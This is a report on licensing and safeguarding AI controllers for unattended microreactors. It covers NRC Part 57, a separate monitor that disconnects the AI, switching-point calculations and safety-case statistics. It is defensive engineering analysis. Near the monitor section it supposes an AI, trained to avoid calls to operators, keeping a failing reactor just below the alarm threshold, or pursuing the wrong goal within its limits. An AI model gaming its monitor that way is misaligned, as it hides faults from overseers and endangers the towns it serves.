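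The licence holder proposes a crew size in a staffing plan, supports the plan with studies of what people can reliably do, and needs the NRC's approval. The plan then becomes part of the operating licence, and any later change needs a licence amendment. For example, a company with approval for two people to watch ten reactors could not give those two other duties on its own.

**Manual shutdown.** The equipment must let licensed people judge the plant's condition in an emergency and immediately shut the reactor down by hand. This also applies to operator-independent plants. A remote centre would need a way to shut the reactor down without going through the AI, since the AI's failure might be the reason for the shutdown.

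**Departing from the licence in an emergency.** A generally licensed operator or a senior operator may authorise a departure from licence conditions when public health and safety require it. The NRC does not expect generally licensed operators to have any safety function, but it gives them this power because it cannot predict every situation. Software has no such power. If obeying the licence became dangerous, an AI would have to keep within its limits and call a person, so somebody with the authority to decide must be within reach at all times.

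The **load-following** clause would let an AI do the most. It would allow a plant to change its output automatically to match expected demand, as long as some measure prevents the demand for power from endangering the reactor. That measure may be an automated control system, automatic protective features, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can intervene at once. Because any of these may be enough, the clause would allow load following with nobody watching.

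Under this definition, the AI could itself be the "automated control system" that refuses dangerous demands, which would leave its judgement as the only safeguard against its own mistakes. Country A should therefore insist on automatic protective features that are separate from the AI. The definition also covers only signals from outside, so it easily includes an AI that carries out a request from the grid company, but may not include one that forecasts demand and picks the output itself.

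### A statute about individuals

The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as any individual who manipulates the controls of a nuclear facility, and section 107 directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set conditions for licensing operators, determine their qualifications and issue their licences. The NRC reads this as a duty to license anyone who manipulates the controls. Yet the agency also foresees reactors whose controls nobody manipulates. Its public summary, *Proposed Part 57*, lists design features and programmes "enabling off site or autonomous operation" that applicants may include. The proposal would also require sites with no staff to check their stock of more highly enriched fuel at least every six months instead of every year.

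If a reactor runs itself for a year, whom has the NRC licensed to operate it, and what did that person operate?

One answer is that the Act does not address automatic equipment. It requires any individual who manipulates the controls to have a licence, but it does not require that an individual manipulate them. Nobody licenses the automatic equipment that already moves control rods and trips reactors, and on this view an AI is a more capable version of that equipment.

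On the other hand, Congress told the NRC to determine the qualifications of operators, which makes little sense unless it expected reactors to have operators. An automatic controller that only holds one temperature leaves nearly every other decision to the operator. An AI with a wider task takes over more of the decisions that the Act was meant to leave to a qualified individual. If the people who hold a general licence never touch the controls, the licence could look like a formality that keeps the agency within the letter of the law.

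Another reading is that somebody always manipulates the controls, only less directly. The licensed operator who gives the AI its target for the evening would then be manipulating them, much as a driver using cruise control is still driving. This reading keeps the statute workable, but it may cover too many people. An engineer in Country B who sends an update also changes how the control rods will move. The word "directly" in the definition of controls probably excludes that engineer, as long as the update goes through the licence holder's tests before use. It would not exclude an engineer who logged in and adjusted a running reactor, so the developer's staff should have no live connection to the controls.

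The first answer seems the best reading of the words, and long practice supports it. But it is less secure than it would have been a few years ago, because American judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. The statute may also have changed. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which became law in 2026, has a title on nuclear licensing. An applicant should therefore check the current text of section 107.

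The NRC has not decided whether to allow remote and autonomous operation at all, and it asks the public about this in Question 10 of the proposal. The summary's statement that Part 57 "permits" such features is therefore stronger than the proposal supports.

### Reasons for and against

The economic case for unattended operation rests on staffing costs. Some microreactors would produce only a few kilowatts and few would exceed several tens of megawatts, and no remote village can pay 20 licensed people to watch one. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) lists the intended users as data centres, the military, disaster relief and places without a grid, and quotes Nieh's aim of deploying microreactors "with safety, scale, and speed". The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how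 heavily future savings are discounted. That figure covers the whole rule, including faster licensing and lighter environmental review, so it does not isolate the savings from unattended operation.

A reactor that needs no human help in an accident may also be safer without a crew, which would add little protection and bring some risk of its own. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the state of the plant. This is a good argument for designs that leave people little to do, but a weaker one for an AI controller, which can also misread a plant.

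The first objections are to the dose test. A reactor passes it based on an analysis, and new designs have little operating history to check the analysis against. The NRC partly concedes this by giving emergency powers to people who are supposed to have no safety role. The test also counts only radiation, so ten reactors could pass it even if they all shut down together and left ten towns without heat in January.

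A bigger worry is how many checks Part 57 would relax together. The site may have no staff and no resident NRC inspector, since the agency would rely on targeted inspections. The reactor could stand within a population centre. Applicants could also propose their own definitions of "safety-related" and "basic component", subject to justification. These terms determine whether a supplier must report defects, so a proposed definition could leave the AI controller outside the reporting rules. Each relaxation may be reasonable for a reactor that can hardly hurt anyone, but they all depend on the same accident analysis. If that analysis is wrong, there may be nobody on site to notice.

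These objections justify limiting unattended operation to cases where the accident analysis includes the AI's worst behaviour and the definition of a basic component cannot exclude the AI, but they do not justify keeping four licensed people at every microreactor.

### Britain, Canada and the grid

Britain does not license individual reactor operators. The conditions of a nuclear site licence make the licence holder responsible for choosing and authorising them. Condition 12 requires suitably qualified and experienced people for any duty that may affect safety, and condition 26 forbids any operation that may affect safety except under the control and supervision of such people. The conditions do not set a crew size, and the question of who is physically operating the controls does not arise. But "control and supervision" is hard to reconcile with a reactor that nobody is watching. A British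 applicant would have to show either that the AI's power changes cannot affect safety or that someone at a remote centre actually supervises them.

Canada's approach falls between the two. Its nuclear regulator certifies people individually, as the NRC does, but each facility's licence names the positions that need a certified person. The regulator could therefore write a licence for a remotely run microreactor without first changing a general rule. However, the licence holder must also have enough qualified workers "present" to carry on the licensed activity safely, which raises the question of where those workers have to be.

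The North American power grid shows that automatic control can coexist with personal certification. Reliability standard PER-003 requires the organisations that balance supply and demand to staff their real-time control desks with people certified by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Software sends many power stations a new output signal every few seconds, and the standard does not require a person to approve each one. This works partly because a certified person is always at the desk, so the example does not support leaving a control room empty. It does suggest that a law can require a qualified human to be in charge without requiring that person to carry out every action.

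### The ten reactors

Suppose Country A has copied the American rules, including Part 57 as proposed. Under Part 50, the licence holder's plan fails because two people cannot be at ten sets of controls and the AI is not allowed to adjust output to follow demand. Part 53 could allow the small crew if the analysis supports it, but the licence holder would still have to argue that the AI is equipment.

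Part 57 offers the best route. The example assumes that each reactor stays safe after an accident without human help. This strongly supports operator-independent status but isn't enough to establish it, because the test is based on a dose that the licence holder must calculate. The calculation should include a case in which the AI pushes a reactor as hard as the equipment allows while a sensor gives false readings. If the dose is under 1 rem, the two people at the remote centre may work under a general licence.

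They then need a shutdown control for each reactor that still works if the AI fails. They also need the authority to depart from the licence in an emergency, and a staffing plan showing that two people can cope when several reactors need attention at once. If the studies show that two people can manage three disturbed reactors but not ten, the licence holder needs more people on call or a limit on how many reactors the AI may control at once.

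Each licensed operator has five reactors to watch, so the licence holder should rely on separate automatic limits, rather than on the operator, to safeguard load following from the first day, even while it calls the operation supervised. It would then already have the safeguard that unattended operation needs.

On these terms, Country A could lawfully approve supervised power changes. Unattended operation depends on whether the final rule keeps the load-following clause and how the regulator answers Question 10, and the licence holder controls neither. Before spending money on unattended operation, the licence holder should ask the regulator for a written decision that the AI is equipment, that its adjustments are not "manipulation" by an unlicensed person, and that a named individual on each shift is in charge of each reactor.

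## Choosing what the AI may control and setting its limits

Even if Country A's regulator agrees that the AI is equipment, the licence holder must still specify which jobs it wants the AI to do. "Running the reactor" is too broad, because it covers both reducing the output by one per cent and restarting after an unexplained shutdown. Engineers divide such work by function allocation, in which they list what the plant must do and assign each item to a person or a machine.

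### Listing the functions and assigning them

The NRC describes an established method in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review how well a plant's design suits the people who run it. The applicant starts from two goals, protecting the public and generating power, and breaks each one down to particular pieces of equipment or human actions. For example, protecting the public requires removing heat from the reactor. One way to do that is to pump in water and let hot coolant out through a relief valve. For each main function, the applicant also records which readings show when the function is needed, whether it is working and when it can stop. Someone will later need those readings to judge whether the AI is doing its job.

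The applicant then chooses a level of automation for each function. The guide lists fully manual control, shared operation, operation by consent (the machine acts when a person directs it to), operation by exception (the machine acts alone except in situations defined in advance) and fully automatic control. Good reasons to automate a function are that it needs a very fast response, constant repetition or great precision. Good reasons to give it to a person are that it needs judgement, or that people who never perform it would lose track of what the plant is doing or get bored.

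This method is older than modern AI. Dickerson, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a presentation from the NRC's research office, explains that the review criteria rely mainly on research from the 1980s and 1990s, which reviewed methods dating back to 1951. Dickerson's team screened 8,729 citations and reviewed 123 sources to see whether the methods still work, and concluded that they do not necessarily need to change. But the team warned that giving the machine more to do can make people worse at their remaining tasks. They may disengage, or distrust the machine and take manual control at a bad moment.

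The method needs one addition for the ten reactors, because NUREG-0711 divides work between people and automation without distinguishing an AI from a simple automatic valve. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027, makes this distinction. Automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, whereas an autonomous system learns from data when to act and what to do. Engineers can read a written rule and test it at its limits, which they cannot do with a trained model. It therefore makes sense to use conventional automation for everything a fixed rule does well, and to consider the AI only for the rest.

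*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, describes a tank in the chemical industry whose level a conventional controller could not manage. A machine-learning controller managed it perfectly once trained. Bye argues that a nuclear plant might accept such a controller if it had few inputs and outputs. Engineers could then test it for its intended use, and a back-up safety system would limit the harm if it failed.

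Each function raises three questions: how bad an error would be, how much time there would be to correct it, and whether engineers can test the controller across the situations it will encounter. The table applies these questions to the ten reactors.

| Function | Consequence of an error | Time available | Testability | Given to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at a limit | Severe | Seconds | High, because the rule is fixed | Protection system |
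| Hold power at a target | Usually mild | Seconds to minutes | High | Conventional control system |
| Choose the target and rate of change as demand shifts | Mild inside the limits, but a town may lose power | Minutes | Partial | AI, inside the operating envelope |
| Spot early signs of wear | Mild if a person checks | Days | Partial | AI advises, a person decides |
| Restart after an unexplained shutdown | Possibly severe | Hours | Low, because each case differs | Licensed operator |
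| Change the limits or the AI's goals | Possibly severe at all ten reactors | Days | Low | Licence holder |

Under this allocation, the AI sends a target power and a rate of change to the conventional control system, which moves the control rods. These two numbers are easy to check, but the licence holder gives up any benefit that finer control of the rods might have brought.

Under NUREG-0711, applicants should also add up all the duties they have assigned to people, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails, because duties that each look reasonable may together be too much. For example, a licensed operator who can restart one reactor while watching four others may not be able to restart three at once.

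The same questions can lead to different answers in other settings. Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI balance a power grid without human involvement when the balancing happens in milliseconds, which is too fast for people, provided that safeguards are in place. They would require a person's approval before the AI restores service after a failure, because an error could cause major harm and there is time to ask. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this division on a grid.

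### The NRC's scale of autonomy

The NRC's plan includes a scale of how much an AI does. At Level 0 there is no AI, and at Level 1 the AI provides insight that does not affect safety or control. At Level 2 it advises on actions, and at Level 3 it operates under supervision. At Level 4 it acts without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The ten reactors are now at Level 2. Unattended operation does not fit the levels neatly, because the AI would act with nobody watching but still call a person when needed. An application should therefore state who responds to a call and how quickly, rather than rely on a level number.

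The NRC calls the levels "notional", and they are a planning aid rather than a rule. It released a newer AI plan in September 2025, so an applicant should ask whether NRC staff still use the scale. The scale ranks systems by how little people do, not by how much damage the AI could cause. A Level 3 system that adjusts power within a narrow band could be safer than a Level 2 system that gives bad advice on a restart to a tired person who accepts it.

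### How different controllers choose an action

Suppose again that a reactor has to cut its output by a tenth this evening. Three kinds of AI controller would do this differently.

**Model-predictive control** uses a model of the reactor to choose control moves. Every few seconds, the software searches among possible series of moves and predicts the power and temperature that each would produce. It rules out any series that would break a limit and picks the best of the rest, for example the one that follows demand most closely with the least rod movement. It makes only the first move in that series, then measures the plant again and repeats the search. In the learned version, a neural network trained on plant or simulator data makes the predictions.

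Engineers can read the limits in the software and compare each prediction with what the reactor then did, so they should notice early if the model is becoming inaccurate. However, the limits apply to the predicted temperature, so if the model is wrong, the software can choose a harmful move that it has calculated to be safe.

**Reinforcement learning** trains software in a simulator, where it tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns a policy, a formula that turns readings into actions. At the plant, the software only has to calculate the formula. The University of Michigan (2025) describes a simulation in which such software matched a microreactor's output to demand by rotating its control drums, cylinders that change how many neutrons stay in the core. Majdi Radaideh, the study's senior author, says model-predictive control often struggles to work in real time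 because it must keep repeating its optimisation.

A basic policy is fast, but it gives engineers no prediction to check. Its training may also have included the limits only as penalties in the score, so it may have learned to avoid crossing them in the simulated situations without having any rule that forbids it.

**A language-model agent** writes its command as text, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far, and other software carries out the command. The agent can take account of a written procedure or an unusual request from the grid company, which the other two kinds cannot easily do. But the same request can lead to different commands on different occasions, and a small change in wording may also change the command.

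Bye considers language models much harder to approve than other machine learning systems, which engineers can validate, to some extent, to confirm that the same input gives the same output. Bye notes that developers may be pleased with answers that are right 94% of the time, while nuclear control needs failure rates nearer one in a million. If the AI made one decision an hour at each of the ten reactors, 94% accuracy would mean about 14 wrong decisions a day.

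Bye's distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified. Engineers can make a language model largely repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next piece of text. A perfectly repeatable controller can still behave unexpectedly when it receives an untested combination of readings. Repeatability mainly helps investigators reproduce a fault.

Model-predictive control looks like the best choice for the ten reactors, because demand changes over minutes and the software has time to search for a plan. A language model could still explain the plan to the licensed operators.

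### Results in simulation and on real machines

Language models can do better than their reputation suggests, at least in simulation. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to change the power of a simulated pressurised water reactor. Given a starting power and a target, the model returned six numbers describing how to move two groups of control rods. The team trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and tested each on 2,000 new runs.

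With 1,000 examples, the final power was within 1% of the target in 6.0% of runs. With 100,000 examples, this rose to 92.0%, and the average error fell from 10.05% to 0.61%. No run with 100,000 examples missed by more than 10%, but 160 of the 2,000 runs missed by more than 1%, and about 50 of those missed by more than 5%.

The test was also easier than real control in some ways. The model gave one command per run, from the same starting rod positions, in a reactor with nothing wrong with it. Lee and colleagues state that they did not address sensor faults or abnormal operation. They scored only the final power, so a run could pass even if the power had overshot on the way. (A real controller would have one advantage, since it could measure the result and correct its course.)

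The model also moved only the second group of rods in 76% of its commands, although just 30% of its training examples did so. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model finding the more reliable method, but acknowledge that the fixed starting positions influenced it. The preference was harmless here, but someone who knew only the training data would not have predicted it.

The evidence from a real reactor is less quantitative. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the Purdue University test in more detail. Computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod at the reactor in Indiana, over a link that included a cloud system in Virginia. The team smoothed out small power fluctuations without anyone on site moving a rod by hand, and the reactor's own safety controls could always override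 the computers.

The team began with a conventional digital control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model running in simulation software. The laboratory's announcement does not make clear whether the learned model ever moved the real rod, and it does not give the size of the power changes or the control error. The test is therefore stronger evidence for remote automatic control than for AI control. Purdue's reactor also runs at low power, so it is a poor test of how an AI behaves near a temperature limit.

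*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer replica behind this work and shows that it could estimate the reactor's condition and make short-term forecasts throughout an operating cycle. The paper presents this as groundwork for studying autonomous control. Its requirements for such a replica include accuracy above 90%. That may be enough for planning a power change, but it would be a weak basis for enforcing a limit where a few degrees matter.

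Learned control has gone further on fusion machines, where hot gas can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that Princeton researchers tested their PACMAN software in five experiments on a real machine, with people setting the goals and the AI making the split-second decisions. The experiments show that AI can control demanding hardware, though a fusion machine has different hazards from a fission reactor.

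### A simple monitor around the AI

None of these results would justify trusting an AI to respect a temperature limit unaided. The usual answer is to put something simpler between the AI and the plant. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace this arrangement to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a decision module hands control to a verified fallback whenever the system nears the edge of its safe range. At one of the ten reactors it could work as follows:

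1. The AI proposes a target power and a rate of change.
2. A separate monitor checks that both numbers are within fixed ranges and that the command arrived on time. It blocks any command that fails.
3. The monitor also reads the reactor's temperature, power and pressure, and compares each one with a switching point.
4. If everything passes, the command goes to the conventional control system.
5. If a reading reaches its switching point, the monitor disconnects the AI. The conventional control system then brings the reactor to a steady condition that engineers chose in advance.
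6. If the reading keeps rising, the protection system shuts the reactor down at its own limit.

The AI should not regain control automatically when the temperature falls. Otherwise, if nobody noticed, it could repeatedly push the temperature up to the switching point, lose control of the reactor, and regain it once the reactor cooled. A licensed operator should find out why the monitor acted before the AI regains control.

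The monitor only compares numbers, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test the AI. They also do not need to predict what the AI will do. Bye similarly notes that if conventional systems provide the protection, the applicant may not have to prove that the AI itself is safe. The applicant still has to prove that the monitor and the fallback work, and part of that proof is statistical.

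An AI's own confidence cannot replace the monitor. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a learned model can be confident but wrong in conditions it has never seen, and that its estimate of its own reliability has the same blind spots as its decisions. Their company, MSBAI, sells a system built on this principle, and parts of the reactor version are still research goals, but the argument does not depend on the product.

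The monitor should be at the reactor and not at the remote centre, so that it still works when the communications link fails.

### Calculating the switching point

The monitor has to act early, because a reactor keeps heating up for a while after the AI loses control. The rule is:

switching point = limit − (fastest rise × response time) − margin

Suppose the protection system shuts the reactor down at 650 °C. The temperature can rise by at most 2 °C per second and the response takes 10 seconds, so the temperature could rise by 20 °C during the response. Engineers also want a margin of 5 °C, so the switching point is 650 − 20 − 5 = 625 °C. In the worst case, the reactor peaks at 645 °C without shutting down, so the town keeps its power.

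The result depends on accurate inputs. As in the accident analysis, the figure for the fastest temperature rise has to be based on the AI's worst possible commands. If the true figure were 3 °C per second, a reactor that switched at 625 °C would reach 655 °C and shut down. A mechanical limit on rod speed is valuable because it stops the temperature from rising faster than assumed, even if the monitor lets a bad command through.

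The response time ends when the temperature stops rising, which happens after the AI loses control. It might include one second for the sensor to register the change, one for the monitor to switch and eight for the rods to move and the heating to stop. An engineer who left out the eight seconds would calculate a switching point of 641 °C, and the reactor could pass 650 °C before the fallback had any effect.

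The margin covers smaller errors, such as a sensor that reads slightly low. If the sensor reads 5 °C low, the true temperature at switching is 630 °C and the worst-case peak is 650 °C, which uses up the whole margin.

A larger margin leaves the AI less room to work in. If the reactor normally runs at 615 °C, a switching point of 625 °C gives the AI ten degrees, and doubling the margin would reduce that to five. Engineers can gain room more safely by speeding up the response than by shrinking the margin. Cutting the response time from 10 seconds to 5 would raise the switching point to 635 °C with the same margin.

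Each monitored quantity needs its own calculation. For a quantity that must not fall too low, such as coolant flow, engineers start from the limit and add the expected change and the margin, rather than subtracting them.

### What the monitor cannot catch

A faulty sensor can defeat the monitor. If the temperature reading sticks at 610 °C, the monitor will go on approving commands while the reactor heats up. The usual defence is to use several sensors, preferably of different types, and disconnect the AI when they disagree. The protection system should have its own sensors, or one fault could disable both it and the monitor.

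The monitor also misses **hazards that nobody chose to measure**. An AI that follows demand closely might heat and cool a reactor fifty times a day without reaching 625 °C, and the repeated changes could still crack metal parts over several years. A monitor at one reactor also does not detect that the other nine are cutting their output at the same moment. The licence holder can limit the number of temperature changes per day and how many reactors may change power at once. But Sharma and Pursiainen argue that connected infrastructure sometimes fails in ways that no designer imagined, so no list of limits will be complete, which is one reason to keep people who can take over.

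**Needless shutdowns** are a different kind of failure because the monitor itself causes them. If each reactor shut down needlessly once a year, the ten towns would have a total of ten outages a year. The monitor should therefore hand over to conventional control first and leave shutdown to the protection system.

Identical monitors also have the same faults. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience in which the main worry about digital nuclear controls was software faults common to every copy, and the established defence was to use equipment of different designs. Typing 525 instead of 625 into the shared settings would disconnect the AI at all ten reactors at once, so the licence holder should change settings at one reactor before the others. The fallback should not use the AI developer's software, because one fault could then disable both the AI and the fallback.

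Finally, the AI can pursue **the wrong goal** without breaking any limit. Suppose the licence holder trains it to reduce wear on the equipment. On a cold evening, the AI might hold a reactor at its lowest permitted power while the town runs short of heat, and the monitor would approve every command because the reactor was cool and steady. If the training score penalises calls to the licensed operators, the AI might learn to keep a slowly failing reactor just below the alarm threshold.

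A minimum supply for each town would prevent the cold evening, but the licence holder can write such rules only for problems it has thought of. Before the AI controls a real reactor, engineers should search the simulator for behaviour that scores well but that no competent operator would accept. Once the AI is in control, someone at the licence holder should regularly compare what it did with what the towns needed, including on days when no alarm sounded.

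## Proving the system safe enough to license

After the licence holder chooses the AI's jobs and limits, it has to convince Country A's regulator that these will keep ten reactors safe. In Britain it would do this with a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An American applicant submits a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose, and the NRC's reviewers reply with questions called requests for additional information.

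### Claims, arguments and evidence

For example, the claim might be that the monitor will disconnect the AI in time to keep a reactor below its shutdown limit of 650 °C. The evidence might be a record of 3,000 tests in which the monitor acted at 625 °C. The argument is that this record supports the claim because the temperature can rise by at most 20 °C after the monitor acts, and the tests included the most harmful commands the AI can send. If every test used working sensors, the argument is incomplete, because the record supports only the narrower claim that the monitor works when its sensors do.

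Specialists use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. The licence holder should look for defeaters before the regulator does, and either remove each one (here, by adding a second type of sensor) or state how much doubt remains.

The overall claim for the ten reactors would be that the AI can adjust their power within the operating envelope without exposing the public to more risk than the regulator has approved. Engineers can't test that directly, so they divide it into smaller claims.

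| Claim | Evidence | What the regulator should check |
|---|---|---|
| The protection system can shut each reactor down whatever the AI does | Design drawings; tests with the AI sending its worst commands | Whether the two systems share a sensor, network or power supply |
| The monitor disconnects the AI in time | Calculation of the switching point; tests at the plant | Whether engineers measured the response time or assumed it |
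| The AI rarely needs the monitor | Trials in the simulator and at the plant | Whether the trials resemble service |
| Licensed operators can take over | Exercises with real shifts | Whether several reactors needed help at once |
| The case still holds after a change | Records of software versions, training data and settings | Whether the installed version is the tested one |

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock American review in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared the application and Sandia National Laboratories supplied the method for evaluating it. The AI diagnosed faults in equipment that purifies liquid sodium, a reactor coolant. The method begins with a readiness check, which grades the application from 1 to 4 on performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability. A system whose performance nobody has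 measured gets a 1.

The reviewers then asked how the team had divided its data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and how staff would decide when to recalibrate the AI. Vilim and colleagues concluded that the required accuracy should depend on how an error affects the plant, and that the best-performing model may not make the safest system. At the ten reactors, a controller that follows demand slightly less closely but stays well away from the switching point might be better. Argonne's AI only diagnosed faults, so the exercise did not have to address an AI that operates equipment.

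### Why a trained model is hard to defend

Much of the evidence that ordinary software is safe comes from how engineers built it. British practice calls for two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system, and "independent confidence-building measures" are checks by people who did not build it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why both kinds of evidence are weaker for a trained model.

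Nobody writes a trained model's rules, so a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to the part of the program that carries it out. Independent checkers can do little except feed the model inputs and look at the outputs. With ordinary software, they would concentrate on boundary values, such as a temperature just above a limit, because they can predict what happens in between, but a trained model can fail far from any boundary. Good practice in AI development also changes so quickly that a standard may soon be out of date.

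Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, but it does not conclude that regulators should refuse AI. British law requires licence holders to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, and an AI can meet that test if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. The safety case must then show that the monitor and fallback keep the plant safe when the AI makes mistakes.

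This reasoning supports the case for a robot that enters a radioactive building in place of a person. It gives less support to the AI at the ten reactors, which mainly saves staff costs and has little safety benefit to offset its risks. The licence holder would therefore have to show that the AI adds almost no risk.

The risk from an AI also depends on whether its failures can be detected. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates an AI with a minor effect on safety functions as low risk if its failures are detectable and medium risk if they are not. For an AI with a significant effect, the ratings rise to medium and high. A plausible command based on a slightly wrong temperature is harder to detect than a command for twice the permitted power, so the licence holder should devote more of its argument to it.

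### What guidance regulators have issued

In September 2024, the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators published a joint paper of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sorts AI systems by how much they do on their own and how serious their failure would be. It also warns, in a passage quoted by Adelard, that staff may second-guess an AI or trust it so much that they stop checking it.

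Adelard observes that many organisations have published lists of AI principles, but with very little discussion of how to apply them to a particular device. Before a principle such as "transparency" can be used in a safety case, someone has to turn it into a claim about one controller, divide the claim into parts and decide what evidence would support each part. Adelard lists this as research that still needs doing.

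A month after the joint paper, the NRC published an assessment of its own rules. The reviewers examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they checked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides. Some guides imply that a person will carry out an action, a problem that AI controllers also face under the operating rules.

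*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists other gaps. For example, programmes for testing a plant before it starts up may leave out its AI. The assessment recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and checking an AI's calculations. It also found that existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. That is fair for the whole range of uses, since most guides had no gap. But many of the 71 guides with gaps would apply to an AI controller, and only a few to a document assistant.

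Progress since then has been slow. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* reported that the agency was still determining what applicants must show to prove that AI is "safe and secure enough". That September, Dennis presented nine options that a working group had considered. The group preferred various kinds of guidance, and its least preferred options included both writing new rules and changing nothing. It acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. The NRC's page on its AI preparations, updated in November 2026, still describes the 2024 assessment as a foundation for future work and lists no guide for AI controllers.

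The NRC has done more work on AI that monitors equipment than on AI that controls it. A February 2026 report explores a way to match scrutiny to risk, and an NRC presentation lists the method's four factors: the equipment's importance to safety, what the monitoring software does, what the software's failure would cause, and how well proven the technology is. A regulator could apply the same factors to AI that controls equipment, which would score worse on most of them.

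Britain has concentrated on trial discussions between the regulator, ONR, and licence holders. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) describes discussions of two uses of AI to interpret images. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing rules, but says its findings are not a formal regulatory position. Image analysis is also much easier to check than AI control of a facility, because a person can look at the same image before anyone acts.

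An international exercise with seven regulators and technical bodies looked at AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says participants decided that an AI's ability to explain itself is not enough for uses with high safety implications, and that several layers of protection remain essential. They also called for standards for verifying AI. According to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, they saw the nuclear industry's long study of human decisions as a basis for setting expectations of AI.

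Country A's regulator therefore has no finished checklist to copy. Before the licence holder spends money on trials, it and the regulator should agree in writing which claims the safety case must support and how much evidence each claim needs.

### What thirty thousand clean trials prove

The claim that the AI rarely needs the monitor requires a number. Suppose that a trial is one decision about a reactor's power, and that a failure is a command that the monitor has to block. If the AI fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

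(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the AI's failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the AI fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, the licence holder therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the AI fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the total rises to about 47,000 trials with no second failure.

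The 95% confidence level means that an AI with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would complete 30,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that an AI that passes has a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which also depends on how reliable such AIs usually are.

At one decision an hour each, the ten reactors make 240 decisions a day and would complete 30,000 in 125 days. An AI that passed could still fail many times. The reactors make 87,600 decisions a year, so an AI that failed once in 10,000 decisions would send nearly nine bad commands a year.

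The monitor makes the AI's nine bad commands a year across all ten reactors tolerable. If it misses one in 1,000, a bad command gets through about once every 110 years. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, which is feasible for a device that only compares numbers. But engineers may multiply the AI's error rate by the monitor's miss rate only if the two systems fail independently. A stuck temperature sensor could cause a bad command and also hide it from the monitor, so the safety case has to address shared causes before it uses the multiplied figure.

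### When the sum fails

The formula also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of service. Suppose a sensor is stuck during 1 in 1,000 decisions, and the AI then fails half the time. Its true failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, five times worse than the target. If the trials use only working sensors, all 30,000 can pass without a failure, and the licence holder will calculate a bound on the failure rate that is too low. A fair sample would have contained about 30 decisions with a stuck sensor and about 15 failures.

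Developers often set aside part of their data for testing, but Adelard points out that such a test cannot reveal a weakness that the training and test data share. If all the data came from summer evenings, the AI could pass a test on summer evenings it had never seen and still fail in January.

Some situations are too rare to test by waiting for them to happen. If each reactor has two sensor faults a year, ten reactors provide 20 trials a year, and collecting 30,000 trials would take 1,500 years. Engineers therefore have to create these faults in a simulator, so the safety claim depends on how well the simulator copies the plant. The regulator can check this by asking the licence holder to simulate faults that have really happened and compare the results with plant records.

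Repeated trials can also inflate the count. If a controller always gives the same answer to the same readings, running a scenario a second time gives examiners no new information. Engineers who run 300 different scenarios 100 times each have 30,000 results but only 300 useful trials, so the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100.

Retraining a model to correct one mistake can change its behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle well. Adelard says that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, and expects almost any change to the training to require complete revalidation. The count of clean trials then returns to zero. If the developer in Country B retrained the model every three months, the ten reactors would never complete 125 days on one version.

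After an update, a licence holder might reasonably ask for the old version's operating record to count as some of the evidence that the new version is safe. That seems right when the update only changes the colour of a warning on a screen. It is much harder to justify when the update retrains the model, because the old record describes a different controller.

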